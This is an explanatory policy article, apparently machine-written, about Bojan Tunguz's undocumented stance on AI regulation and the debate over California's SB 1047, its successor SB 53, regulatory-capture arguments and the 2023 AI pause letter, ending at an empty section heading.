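# Bojan Tunguz's opposition to SB 1047 and other AI regulation proposals

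## Who Bojan Tunguz is and what he has said about AI regulation

Bojan Tunguz is a machine-learning engineer and former physicist. He is best known for his record on Kaggle, a website where data scientists compete to build the most accurate predictive models, and for his posts on X (formerly Twitter). This section covers what he has said about a 2023 open letter asking for a pause in AI training and about SB 1047, a 2024 California AI safety bill.

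When the podcast Infinite Loops interviewed Tunguz in October 2023, it introduced him as a "quadruple Kaggle grandmaster" and a senior systems software engineer at Nvidia, the chip company. Grandmaster is Kaggle's highest rank. The site awarded it separately for competitions, shared datasets, published code and forum contributions, and Tunguz reached it in all four. He wrote in an October 2025 newsletter issue, excerpted on Reletter's *Bojan's Newsletter* page, that he started at Nvidia at the end of 2019. An undated profile on the same page connects him with RAPIDS, Nvidia's free software for doing data science on graphics chips. It is unclear whether he still works at the company.

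Nvidia has a commercial interest in the growth of AI because developers train and run their models on its chips. PC Gamer makes this point in *Nvidia CEO Jensun Huang critiques 'well respected people who have painted a doomer narrative'* and adds that the company reached a valuation of $5 trillion. "Doomer" is a dismissive name for someone who thinks AI may well cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Jensen Huang, the chief executive, complained about the doomer narrative, though he also granted that doomers say a lot of sensible things. Tunguz's job at Nvidia doesn't show that he shares Huang's opinions, or why he would.

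The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the pause letter in March 2023. The letter, reprinted in thezvi's *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The labs and outside experts would use that time to write shared safety rules. The letter also called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly.

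SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to add safeguards against misuse, such as cyberattacks on power plants, and to submit their safety plans to the state attorney general, according to the Los Angeles Times article *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024). Fortune (2024) reported that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system.

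A search of news articles, newsletters and thread archives found no post by Tunguz on the pause letter, SB 1047, any other AI rule or "doomers", so his opposition cannot be dated, quoted or explained. This may be more because old posts on X are poorly preserved outside the site than because he rarely wrote about the subject. The economist Tyler Cowen argued against the pause, and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li wrote that SB 1047, though well meant, would harm American innovation, but nothing shows that Tunguz would have made the same arguments.

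Tunguz's available public comments are mostly about the technology itself. The *Infinite Loops* interview came about six months after the pause letter, and its published list of topics includes the problems that language models cannot solve, how fast AI would change different sectors, "Disruption vs. Destruction" and whether artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work) is possible. Regulation is not on the list, and the list does not include Tunguz's views on any of the topics.

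His newsletter, *Bojan's Newsletter*, gives a better idea of his outlook, at least for 2025. In January of that year the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model built to reason through problems step by step. R1 is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters, run it and modify it. Tunguz wrote on January 23 that it felt like "the real thing", and four days later that many of the reasons for the excitement were good ones. On January 29 he wrote that the need to do machine learning development on one's own machine, with plenty of memory on the graphics card, was underestimated. His preference for local hardware seems to be long-standing. In the October issue, about Nvidia's small desktop AI computer, the DGX Spark, he recalled hoping for a powerful workstation when he joined Nvidia.

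He also thought that progress was speeding up. He subtitled a March 1 piece on a couple of busy weeks in AI "We be accelerating a wee bit more". In May he predicted that everyone would get an AI suited to their own wishes, and a few days later he presented a personalised assistant as a defence against bureaucracy and manipulative salespeople.

All this shows an enthusiast's pleasure in having the machine on his own desk, not a position on regulation. Enthusiasm for R1 doesn't imply opposition to SB 1047. Critics of the bill feared it would discourage companies from releasing open-weight models, but a person can be delighted with a model he can download and still want its developer to test it for dangerous uses first. The bill also would not have put its duties on a hobbyist running a model at home. Andrews, in *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*, describes its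 targets as companies that spend $100 million to train a model or $10 million to modify one.

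## What SB 1047 required and whether it would have harmed innovation and open source

### What the bill required

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have imposed duties on developers of "covered models". The version that both houses passed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing at average cloud prices. An operation is a single arithmetic step, and the total is the usual measure of the computing used to train a model. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) wrote that no publicly released model had yet reached 10^26 operations.

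Under the bill, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model, meaning trained it further, became the developer of a new one if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could revise the operation counts, but apart from yearly inflation adjustments, only a new law could change the dollar amounts.

All the safety duties concerned "critical harm", which meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The term also covered harm on that scale from a model acting with little human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime, and other harms of similar severity. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count. The bill did not cover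 deepfakes or biased hiring software.

Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe when the developer would shut the model down and how it would test for an unreasonable risk of critical harm, including from versions that other people modified. The developer then had to follow the protocol and publish a redacted copy.

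Before releasing a model, the developer also had to run the tests, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them, and take reasonable care over safeguards. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the bill barred the developer from releasing the model or using it commercially. The bill also required developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 and to report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours. It did not require a licence or government permission to train a model.

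The attorney general could sue over violations. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for a later violation. A court could also award damages or order a developer to stop. Other provisions protected whistleblowers, required operators of very large computing clusters to check who their customers were, and set up planning for a public cluster called CalCompute.

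### The August amendments and the votes

Some of the best-known complaints about SB 1047 concern an earlier draft. Nathan Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* lists the changes Wiener made in August 2024. Calvin was a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a sponsor of the bill, so he had an interest in presenting the changes as generous, but his list matches the final text.

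Wiener removed the earlier draft's requirement that developers certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, along with its proposed new regulator, the Frontier Model Division. He limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent risk of it, and he added the $10 million floor for fine-tuning. He also replaced the duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty of "reasonable care", the ordinary negligence standard of acting as a sensible person would in the circumstances. But he made the disclosure rules stricter by requiring developers to publish their protocols and audit reports, which they would previously have sent only to the Division.

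Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* credits the AI company Anthropic with many of these amendments. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, supported the bill and wrote some of the most detailed replies to its critics.

The Senate passed the bill 32–1 in May, Fortune reported. The Assembly passed the amended version on August 28. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, gives the vote as 49–15, while *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, lists it as 48–16. The Senate approved the final text 30–9 the next day, so opposition there had grown even though the bill had become weaker. Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

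### Who would have owed what

Suppose computing costs $1 per 10^18 operations, so 10^26 operations cost $100 million. A lab trains a covered model and releases its weights (the trained parameters). A start-up and a larger firm each fine-tune a copy.

| | Spending on computing | Operations | Duties under SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | $200,000 | 2 × 10^23 | None |
| Larger firm | $40 million | 4 × 10^25 | All the developer's duties, for its own version |
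| Lab | $200 million | 2 × 10^26 | All the developer's duties, including care over the risk from modified versions |

If the lab broke the law and harm followed, it would face a penalty of up to $20 million for a first violation and up to $60 million for a later one, plus damages. The larger firm would face up to $4 million for a first violation if a court counted only the computing the firm itself had bought. The start-up would owe nothing under the bill, though an injured person could sue it for negligence, as they could without SB 1047.

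The larger firm takes on these duties only after spending a lot on fine-tuning. At $1 million per 10^24 operations, $15 million buys 1.5 × 10^25 operations, which is too few to transfer the duties, so the lab would remain responsible for a $15 million fine-tune.

The final text is less clear about the start-up's version. It defines a "covered model derivative" as a fine-tune that stays under the operations threshold and costs *more* than $10 million. Read literally, this means a $200,000 fine-tune is neither a covered model nor a derivative, though Mowshowitz read the bill as leaving the lab responsible for cheap fine-tunes. The wording looks like a drafting mistake. It probably would not have helped the lab much, since the lab's protocol had to address later modifications anyway, and a harm still counted if the lab's original model had materially enabled it.

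### Would it have slowed innovation?

Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and entrepreneur, argued that governments should regulate applications of AI instead of the technology. There is a good case for this. The same model can write a school newsletter or help with a cyberattack, and its developer cannot foresee everything people will do with it. A company that builds a medical product on the model knows much more than the developer about what could go wrong for patients.

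Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI companies, made a similar argument in a letter to Wiener dated August 2. The firm wrote that American technology rules usually begin when a product reaches consumers, and it credited the country's success partly to the freedom to research and publish before then. SB 1047 would have regulated developers from the training stage. The firm added that the industry had no standard measures of AI safety, so developers and auditors would not know what counted as passing. It argued that big companies could handle the legal work, but start-ups would have to pay outside lawyers. It also argued that the bill would impose these burdens while Chinese companies were catching up, and would bring little benefit because building a bioweapon or attacking a power grid is already a crime. Fei-Fei Li, as mentioned earlier, was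 also worried about American innovation.

The argument about applications is convincing for ordinary products but much weaker for critical harm. Someone who wants to make a pathogen will not comply with rules on how a model may be used. Criminal law can punish that person afterwards, but it does not specify what the developer should check before releasing the model. Mowshowitz granted that negligence law already made careless developers liable. He saw transparency as the bill's main addition, because outsiders would see the safety plan and the test results before anything went wrong.

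Wiener also pointed out that the large labs had already promised the White House that they would do this testing. If they meant it, a legal duty would add little burden. Wiener argued that the duty would still be useful because voluntary promises can weaken when a company's leadership changes or competition increases.

Andreessen Horowitz's argument about how many start-ups the bill would affect was weaker. It called the $100 million threshold "largely meaningless" because many AI start-ups had raised more than that. But the threshold applied to the computing cost of training one model, not to the money a company had raised. The firm also named three existing models trained with more than 3 × 10^25 operations and predicted that the number of models under the law would at least triple within a year. But 3 × 10^25 was the threshold for fine-tuning. All three models had been trained from scratch,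 so the higher threshold of 10^26 applied to them.

The letter had a point about growth. It cited an estimate that the computing used to train AI models was growing 4.1-fold a year. If training budgets kept rising, a threshold adjusted only for inflation would cover more companies over time. Mowshowitz conceded that a handful of start-ups might be training models large enough to meet the threshold.

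There is little evidence about the cost of complying. Mowshowitz cited a prediction market that gave an 81% chance that an audit would be available for under $500,000, though he admitted that few people had traded in it. For the lab in the example, $500,000 is 0.25% of the training cost. Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*, a blog post supporting an earlier version of the bill, guessed that safety testing would add less than 1%. These are guesses by people who liked the bill. Still, even if an audit cost ten times as much, the $5 million would be only 2.5% of the lab's training cost.

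The two sides also disagreed about whether companies would leave California. Andreessen Horowitz noted that Apple and Meta had held back AI products in the European Union because of its rules. Wiener (2024) told Congresswoman Zoe Lofgren in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* that moving would achieve nothing, because the bill applied to any developer doing business in the state. He added that people had also predicted an exodus over California's privacy law, which never happened. That precedent supports Wiener, but the bill's text gives less support to his claim about its reach. Andreessen Horowitz complained that nothing in the bill tied a developer to California, and the final version still has no clause about doing business there, so a court would have had to decide how far the law reached.

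In his July letter, Wiener also made the liability sound narrower than it was by telling the investors that the attorney general could sue only if a developer skipped its safety duties and a catastrophe followed. Calvin's list shows that the draft at that time allowed penalties without any harm. Even the final version let a court step in before harm occurred and allowed penalties for less than a catastrophe.

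The amendments addressed the firm's objections to perjury and to the new Division's powers. They also addressed its complaint that the bill had no cost threshold for modified models, at least for the people modifying them. The final text exempted confidential safety documents from public-records requests, which the firm had also asked about.

Accountable AI's *SB 1047* found the innovation objection unconvincing but accepted the complaint about vagueness, agreeing that AI safety has no bright lines, even for developers doing their best. "Reasonable care" is a flexible standard, and a developer may not learn what it means until a court decides. The audit timetable added to the uncertainty. Developers had to start hiring auditors in 2026, but the state had until January 1, 2027 to issue the audit rules, so the first audits might have taken place without them.

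### Would it have harmed open-weight models?

A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for misuse, fix a weakness or withdraw the model, but it can do none of this once it releases the weights. Users can then fine-tune the model until it no longer refuses dangerous requests. SB 1047 would still have required the company to take reasonable care over modified versions, so its lawyers might well have advised it to keep the weights private.

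This would have hurt people who had no duties under the bill. A start-up that builds its product on a free model would have had fewer models to choose from, as would a hobbyist who, like Tunguz, enjoys running models on his own machine. The bill's exemption for small developers therefore doesn't fully answer this objection.

The final text required a developer to be able to shut down only the copies of a model it controlled. That made the argument easier to refute when critics said, as they often did, that the shutdown duty would ban open releases because nobody can switch off a model on a stranger's computer. Mowshowitz called this limit a special exemption for open models and a possible danger in itself. Andreessen Horowitz also objected to an advisory committee that could issue guidelines for open-source developers alone, but the final text has no such committee.

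On liability, Mowshowitz replied that a developer would not be responsible just because someone modified its model and did harm with it. The developer would be liable only if it had failed to take reasonable care and the model had made a material difference. If an attacker could have done the same damage with other tools, the developer would not be liable. He added that a company that could not release a model's weights without negligently risking a catastrophe should not release them.

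Other supporters accepted this consequence too. *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* agreed that once the most capable models could help build nuclear weapons or engineered viruses, the law would stop companies from releasing the weights unless someone found a way to keep the safeguards in place. Its author responded, "Sounds . . . good?" *Thoughts on SB 1047*, which discussed an earlier draft, described a de facto ban on open-sourcing models with hazardous capabilities and called it a reasonable trade-off if lawmakers set the threshold correctly.

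The open-source objection still applied after the amendments to models whose danger was uncertain. A developer that released such a model would take on the legal risk while most of the benefit went to other people, so it might hold back a model that would have done more good than harm. The bill also required courts to consider whether a developer's safety protocol was worse than those of developers with comparably powerful models. A company that released its weights could look bad beside competitors that monitored every user. The bill never took effect, so it is impossible to know how many releases it would have prevented.

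*What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024) proposed regulating the deployment of models but not their release. Big technology companies would still have duties because they mostly sell access to products, while open-source developers would not. The proposal would protect open releases very well, but it has the same weakness as Ng's approach, which is that the person deploying a downloaded model may be the attacker.

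### Why Newsom vetoed it

Newsom's reasons only partly matched the industry's. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data, which is close to Ng's view. He also worried that the bill could curtail innovation, which was the California Chamber of Commerce's main objection. CalChamber (2024) said that the bill would have "stifled AI innovation" and endangered the state's position as the industry's global hub.

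Andreessen Horowitz thought SB 1047 would cover too many developers, while Newsom thought it might miss dangerous small models. A law that addressed his concern would have to cover more companies, including the start-ups the firm wanted to protect. Newsom also disagreed with the firm about whether the state needed a new law, writing that California could not wait for a catastrophe and might have to act alone if Congress did nothing.

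His complaint that the bill applied strict standards to a large system's "most basic functions" is not very persuasive. The tests were for critical harm, and a model that can help plan a cyberattack can still do so even if most people use it to write emails. Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, answered that the safeguards mostly consisted of having a policy, disclosing it and following it. This understates what the bill required, since it also mandated audits and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk.

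### What SB 53 changed

Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener, exactly a year after the veto. Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) traces SB 53 to a report on frontier AI policy that California released in June 2025. The law took effect on January 1, 2026.

SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but replaced the $100 million training cost with a test of company size. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the Longterm Wiki. This addresses the complaint about start-ups that raise huge sums before they earn much. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described as a risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. They must review the framework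 every year and update it within 30 days of a material change, according to the National Law Review. SB 53 also kept SB 1047's whistleblower protections and CalCompute.

Wiener dropped the most disputed duties: the shutdown capability, the yearly audits, the customer checks by operators of computing clusters, and the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. A developer must now explain how it handles catastrophic risk, but the law does not set a required level of safety. The deadline for reporting a serious incident went from 72 hours to 15 days, or 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

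The penalties changed too. McGuireWoods (2025) puts the maximum at $1 million per violation, much less than the $20 million the lab in the example could have owed under SB 1047. But the attorney general can seek the penalty for a misleading statement, without waiting for harm or an imminent threat.

Some of what Wiener dropped may come back through SB 813, which the legislature passed in 2026. The bill would set up a system of independent safety assessments for AI. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, reported a Senate vote of 37–0. The bill still needed the governor's signature at that point.

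It is hard to tell how well SB 53 has worked in its first year. Developers report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but the act exempts those reports from public-records requests, according to Sidley's copy of the text. The office won't begin publishing anonymized summaries until 2027. There is no good evidence yet on whether the law has affected investment, driven companies out of the state or discouraged open-weight releases.

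Commonly quoted figures about California's AI industry do not help much in judging whether SB 1047 would have harmed innovation. Newsom wrote in his veto message that the state had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Regulatory Oversight gave the same number a year later, before SB 53 took effect, apparently repeating the statistic rather than making a new count. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reported in 2024 that Bay Area companies had raised more than $27 billion the year before, over half of all venture funding for AI start-ups worldwide. This is a useful baseline, but a later rise or fall could have many causes besides a state law.

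*Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* included an offer to bet that SB 1047 would not make any big AI company leave California or stop Meta from releasing open models in the near term. Because the bill was vetoed, nobody could settle those bets. SB 53 is a poor test of the same predictions because it leaves out the release ban and the audits that critics expected to cause the harm.

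## Who opposed SB 1047 and the charge of regulatory capture

Some opponents of SB 1047 alleged regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that govern them to suit themselves. They said big AI companies wanted the bill to hold back smaller rivals. But Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed it, and Marc Andreessen, one of the best-known people to allege regulatory capture in AI rules generally, sat on Meta's board.

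### The opponents

Venture investors ran the most visible campaign against SB 1047. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that supported the bill, described Andreessen Horowitz's efforts as "public-facing, confrontational, and dishonest". It also named investors Ron Conway, Reid Hoffman and Garry Tan as influential opponents, and noted that Conway was one of Newsom's biggest donors. The blog relied on anonymous sources from the losing side, so its suggestion that Conway swayed the governor is a guess.

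More than 130 start-up founders signed a letter circulated by Y Combinator, a firm that funds and trains new companies. According to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*, the letter warned that "vague language" in the bill could "kill California tech" and claimed that developers could go to jail just for failing to anticipate misuse of their software. Wiener disputed this. The draft at the time made it perjury to lie to the state about a model's design or testing, which is different from failing to anticipate misuse.

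Google told lawmakers that the bill would make California one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI. Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, wrote that it would discourage companies from releasing open models like Meta's Llama, which people had downloaded more than 300 million times. The Markup noticed that the big companies said very little about the bill's whistleblower protections, even in long letters.

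Academics disagreed about SB 1047. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor who co-founded the AI company Databricks, predicted that if the bill passed, open models from abroad, probably China, would overtake American ones within a year. Newsom vetoed it, and DeepSeek released R1 less than four months later, so China's progress on open models did not depend on the bill becoming law.

According to a report quoted by Astral Codex Ten, members of Congress cited Fei-Fei Li's article against the bill in a letter, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, cited it in her own statement. None of them mentioned that Li had founded a billion-dollar start-up with backing from Andreessen Horowitz. The politicians were therefore relying on an expert with a financial tie to the bill's most prominent opponent, though that doesn't make her argument wrong.

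### The veto letter

In a short *Open Letter* in September 2024, opponents asked Newsom to veto the bill. They argued that SB 1047 would stifle open-source development, which would discourage investment and small businesses. The signatories said they supported "thoughtful regulation" grounded in evidence, but they did not propose any or discuss particular clauses of the bill.

The list had 228 entries by September 16, though at least four names appear twice. Founders and executives of small companies make up much of it. Seven entries come from Black Forest Labs, an AI image company, and three from Andreessen Horowitz or its crypto arm. One signatory worked at OpenAI. Stoica and several people from free-market policy groups also signed. Yann LeCun signed as a professor at New York University, but he was also Meta's chief AI scientist.

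Two signatories listed Nvidia as their employer: Siddhartha Jain, a senior research scientist, and Oleksii Kuchaiev, a director working on AI model alignment. Jain added a message to the governor saying that the open-source community depended on models that big organisations had already trained, and that the bill would make it far too risky for those organisations to release the weights. The two signatures do not establish Nvidia's own position on the bill.

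Tunguz's name is not on the list. This is weak evidence about his view, because signing was voluntary, the organisers were still adding names, and many engineers who disliked the bill must never have seen the letter.

Another signatory, Jeffrey Quesnelle of the start-up Nous Research, wrote that his company had begun moving its corporate offices out of California because of the bill. This is better evidence for the predicted exodus than a general warning, but it is one company's account of its own plans, written to persuade the governor.

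### The supporters

Fortune (2024) reported that Elon Musk called the bill "a tough call" but thought California should probably pass it because of the risk AI posed to the public. His AI company, xAI, also supported it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent AI researchers, were in favour, and more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies signed a letter backing the bill. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had recently finished a period at OpenAI, wrote *In Support of SB 1047*, in which he strongly backed the bill, contrary to OpenAI's official position, and mentioned that the company had never offered him equity.

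The actors' union SAG-AFTRA also supported the bill, although Astral Codex Ten suspected it would have supported almost any bill against AI. The blog also reported that Californians favoured the bill by 62% to 25% in a poll whose wording people from both sides had agreed on. An earlier poll by opponents had used much more loaded language.

Anthropic offered to back the bill if Wiener changed it, and its requests included dropping the Frontier Model Division. Astral Codex Ten counts the company as a supporter after the August amendments.

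### How the capture argument works

Andreessen, who co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, made the argument on a podcast sponsored by his firm (Confino, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the ‘big companies’*). He compared AI regulation to Prohibition, which he said was supported by both "Baptists", who sincerely believed that alcohol was ruining the country, and "bootleggers", who expected to get rich by selling it illegally. In his view, some people sincerely fear AI, and big companies are exploiting their fear.

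The argument starts with the cost of compliance, much of which is fixed. If lawyers, audits and paperwork cost $2 million a year, that would be 0.02% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in sales and 20% for a start-up with $10 million. A big company might therefore welcome a rule that costs it money, because the rule could ruin its competitors. Andreessen said that big companies wanted a "government-protected cartel" in which nobody could compete without "fleets of lawyers".

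Big companies can also afford to help write the rules. Andreessen's example was the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis. He said that banks' lawyers and lobbyists had largely shaped it, and that the same giant banks still dominated the industry afterwards. But they were already dominant before the law, so their continued dominance doesn't show that the law protected them.

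The fear of catastrophe then gives politicians a respectable reason to act. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) made this case in a Wall Street Journal op-ed, which it also reprinted, arguing that safety was the public justification for AI regulation but that the "true purpose" was to suppress open-source innovation and deter start-ups. The firm said big companies could benefit from open models, knowing that the rules would take effect once one of those models became a competitive threat.

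This suspicion had some basis. Fortune (2023) quoted Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, saying that the company had been wrong to share its work openly. He expected open models to become dangerous, but admitted that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Congress in May 2023 that he did not want to slow down start-ups or open source, but added that they would still need to "comply with things".

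*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) made the related argument that if rules stop people from sharing powerful models, only those rich enough to train one or willing to steal one will have access. Even a sincere regulator could bring this about, so showing that the bill's supporters meant well does not answer the argument. That makes it harder to dismiss than Andreessen's.

Several people who signed the veto letter made the charge against SB 1047 itself. Shivani Mitra of Nous Research called the bill "an attempt at regulatory capture by powerful monopolies".

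### Does the argument fit SB 1047?

The argument about fixed costs applies poorly to SB 1047, because the bill's thresholds of $100 million for training and $10 million for fine-tuning left out small developers. The start-up with $10 million in sales would not have had to pay for audits, while its largest competitors would. It could still have suffered if those competitors released fewer open models, but Meta complained about that too, which suggests Meta did not want the bill.

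Astral Codex Ten wrote that the opposition of OpenAI, Meta and Google had proved the capture theory "exactly wrong". Their opposition is strong evidence that the largest companies were not jointly behind the bill. Meta's position is the least surprising, because the company gives its models away. OpenAI's is the hardest to reconcile with Andreessen's theory. Altman had called for regulation in 2023, but a year later his company opposed a bill that would have regulated it, instead of treating the bill as protection from competition. Perhaps OpenAI hoped for a federal law that it could influence more, or perhaps it liked the idea of regulation more than specific rules.

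The case for capture is stronger against Anthropic alone, since the company shaped many of the August amendments, but it used that influence to make the bill lighter. It asked Wiener to remove the Frontier Model Division, which would have accredited auditors and issued guidance to developers. Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended* warned that such an agency would be badly staffed and open to pressure from powerful interests. A company that wanted to turn a regulator against its competitors would presumably have kept the Division.

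This doesn't clear Anthropic completely. Andreessen's theory is mostly about rules that are too heavy for small firms, but companies can also capture a law by talking lawmakers out of rules that the public needs. Both Anthropic's amendments and the other companies' lobbying for a veto could be examples of this.

Some supporters also had financial interests. Musk owned an AI company, and one signatory of the veto letter claimed that supporters had set up businesses to profit from the bill. Dan Hendrycks, founder of the Center for AI Safety, which co-sponsored the bill, had held a stake in an AI company. According to Astral Codex Ten, he gave away about $20 million in equity after critics called it a conflict of interest, which suggests that he wasn't supporting the bill for profit.

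Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a policy group, raised a better objection in his message to Newsom. He argued that if the law required "reasonable care", the safest course for any developer would be to copy the others, and new approaches to safety would become legally risky. If he was right, the big labs' practices could become the legal standard without any lobbying. This is plausible because the bill would have required courts to compare developers' safety protocols.

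The best reply to the point about thresholds is that they can change. From the New World, a newsletter that opposed the bill, called the threshold a moving target that would cover more companies each year, partly because computing was getting cheaper. Cheaper computing alone would not have brought more companies under the final text. If the price of 10^26 operations fell from $100 million to $50 million, a model trained with that many would cost too little to be covered. But a later legislature could have lowered the dollar threshold or added duties, and amending a law is easier than passing the first one.

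So far the thresholds have not fallen. A federal draft from June 2026 used the same $500 million revenue threshold as SB 53, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). But New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws, so opponents were right to expect more regulation after the first law, though it has not yet reached the small companies they were worried about.

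### Company lobbying since 2025

Anthropic supported SB 53 in 2025. The American Bazaar (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic asked Congress not to block state AI laws without first passing a "rigorous" federal one, and that it wanted independent safety tests for the most powerful models. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had just released a draft federal AI law that would have frozen for three years state laws on how companies build AI. In July they introduced a bill based on the draft, the FRONTIER Act.

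The companies then divided over open-weight models. Nvidia organised a public letter that July against any federal attempt to ban or limit them. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, criticised Anthropic's explanation for not signing. OpenAI and Google had not signed at first either, but Masnick wrote that both did within days, after their absence became the main story. Anthropic has never released an open-weight model, so restrictions on them would hurt its competitors more than Anthropic itself. This is the arrangement Andreessen described in 2023, except that two of the three leading labs signed the letter against restrictions.

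Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir and an investor in Anthropic, has also made the capture charge. In September 2026 he warned that the regulation Anthropic and OpenAI were promoting could create an oligopoly, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?*. His warning is more credible than the same one from a competitor because he would presumably profit from Anthropic's share of such an oligopoly.

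On October 16 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes its terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model. Independent evaluators would check the labs' models, and the labs could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

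Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's draft bill put the company's business interests ahead of safety. The draft set no standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves, and did not let the Commerce Department set any. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. The draft would also have overridden SB 53, the law Anthropic had supported a year earlier. Hashim did think its provisions on company security and on AI systems that automate AI research were good.

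This looks much more like the kind of capture that makes rules too weak. A cartel like the one Andreessen described would want strict licences that newcomers could not afford, and the draft had none. Hashim also suggested that Anthropic wanted protection from the Trump administration, which had already targeted it. The company could have had both motives. Anthropic said that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

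Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since proposed a legal "speed limit" on AI systems that build their successors. Parekh (2026) wrote in *AI* on December 3 that the company already runs a 14-day version internally. A company spends little to comply with a rule it already follows, but others may have to spend a lot, so lawmakers should look carefully at who would bear the cost. But a company that believed its own warnings would probably do the same. Parekh also described Amodei and Nvidia's Jensen Huang as on opposite sides all year over China and open-source AI.

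### Where Tunguz fits

Tunguz's documented views overlap with those of SB 1047's opponents mainly on the value of open models. Jain, who worked at the same company, feared that the bill would cut off the supply of these models, and Nvidia's 2026 letter defended them. None of this shows that Tunguz thought the bill threatened open models.

Tunguz's views on compliance costs and the motives of big companies cannot be compared with Andreessen's. The closest point of comparison is Tunguz's hope for a personal AI assistant, which showed as much distrust of salespeople as of bureaucrats.

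## The 2023 pause letter and the case against pausing

SB 1047 would have let developers keep training large models if they took precautions. The pause letter's signers wanted the most advanced training to stop first, so that labs and outside experts could work out what the precautions should be.

### What the letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for the six-month pause to start immediately, be public and verifiable, and include "all key actors". It proposed a government moratorium as a fallback. Other AI research could continue.

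Outside experts would audit the safety protocols written during the pause, and those protocols would have to make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories also wanted longer-term measures, such as new AI regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power and liability for harm.

The letter's signatories argued that labs were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody, not even their makers, could understand, predict or reliably control. They worried about propaganda, lost jobs and "nonhuman minds" that might eventually replace people, and they did not want "unelected tech leaders" to decide such things. OpenAI had written that labs might at some point need independent review before training new systems, and the signatories replied, "That point is now."

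Future of Life Institute staff wrote the letter after consulting experts such as the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Kahn (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories on March 29, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and AI company heads Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. The total later reached 31,810. The early list was unreliable because some people had maliciously added others' names before the institute was ready to publish.

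### Objections and replies

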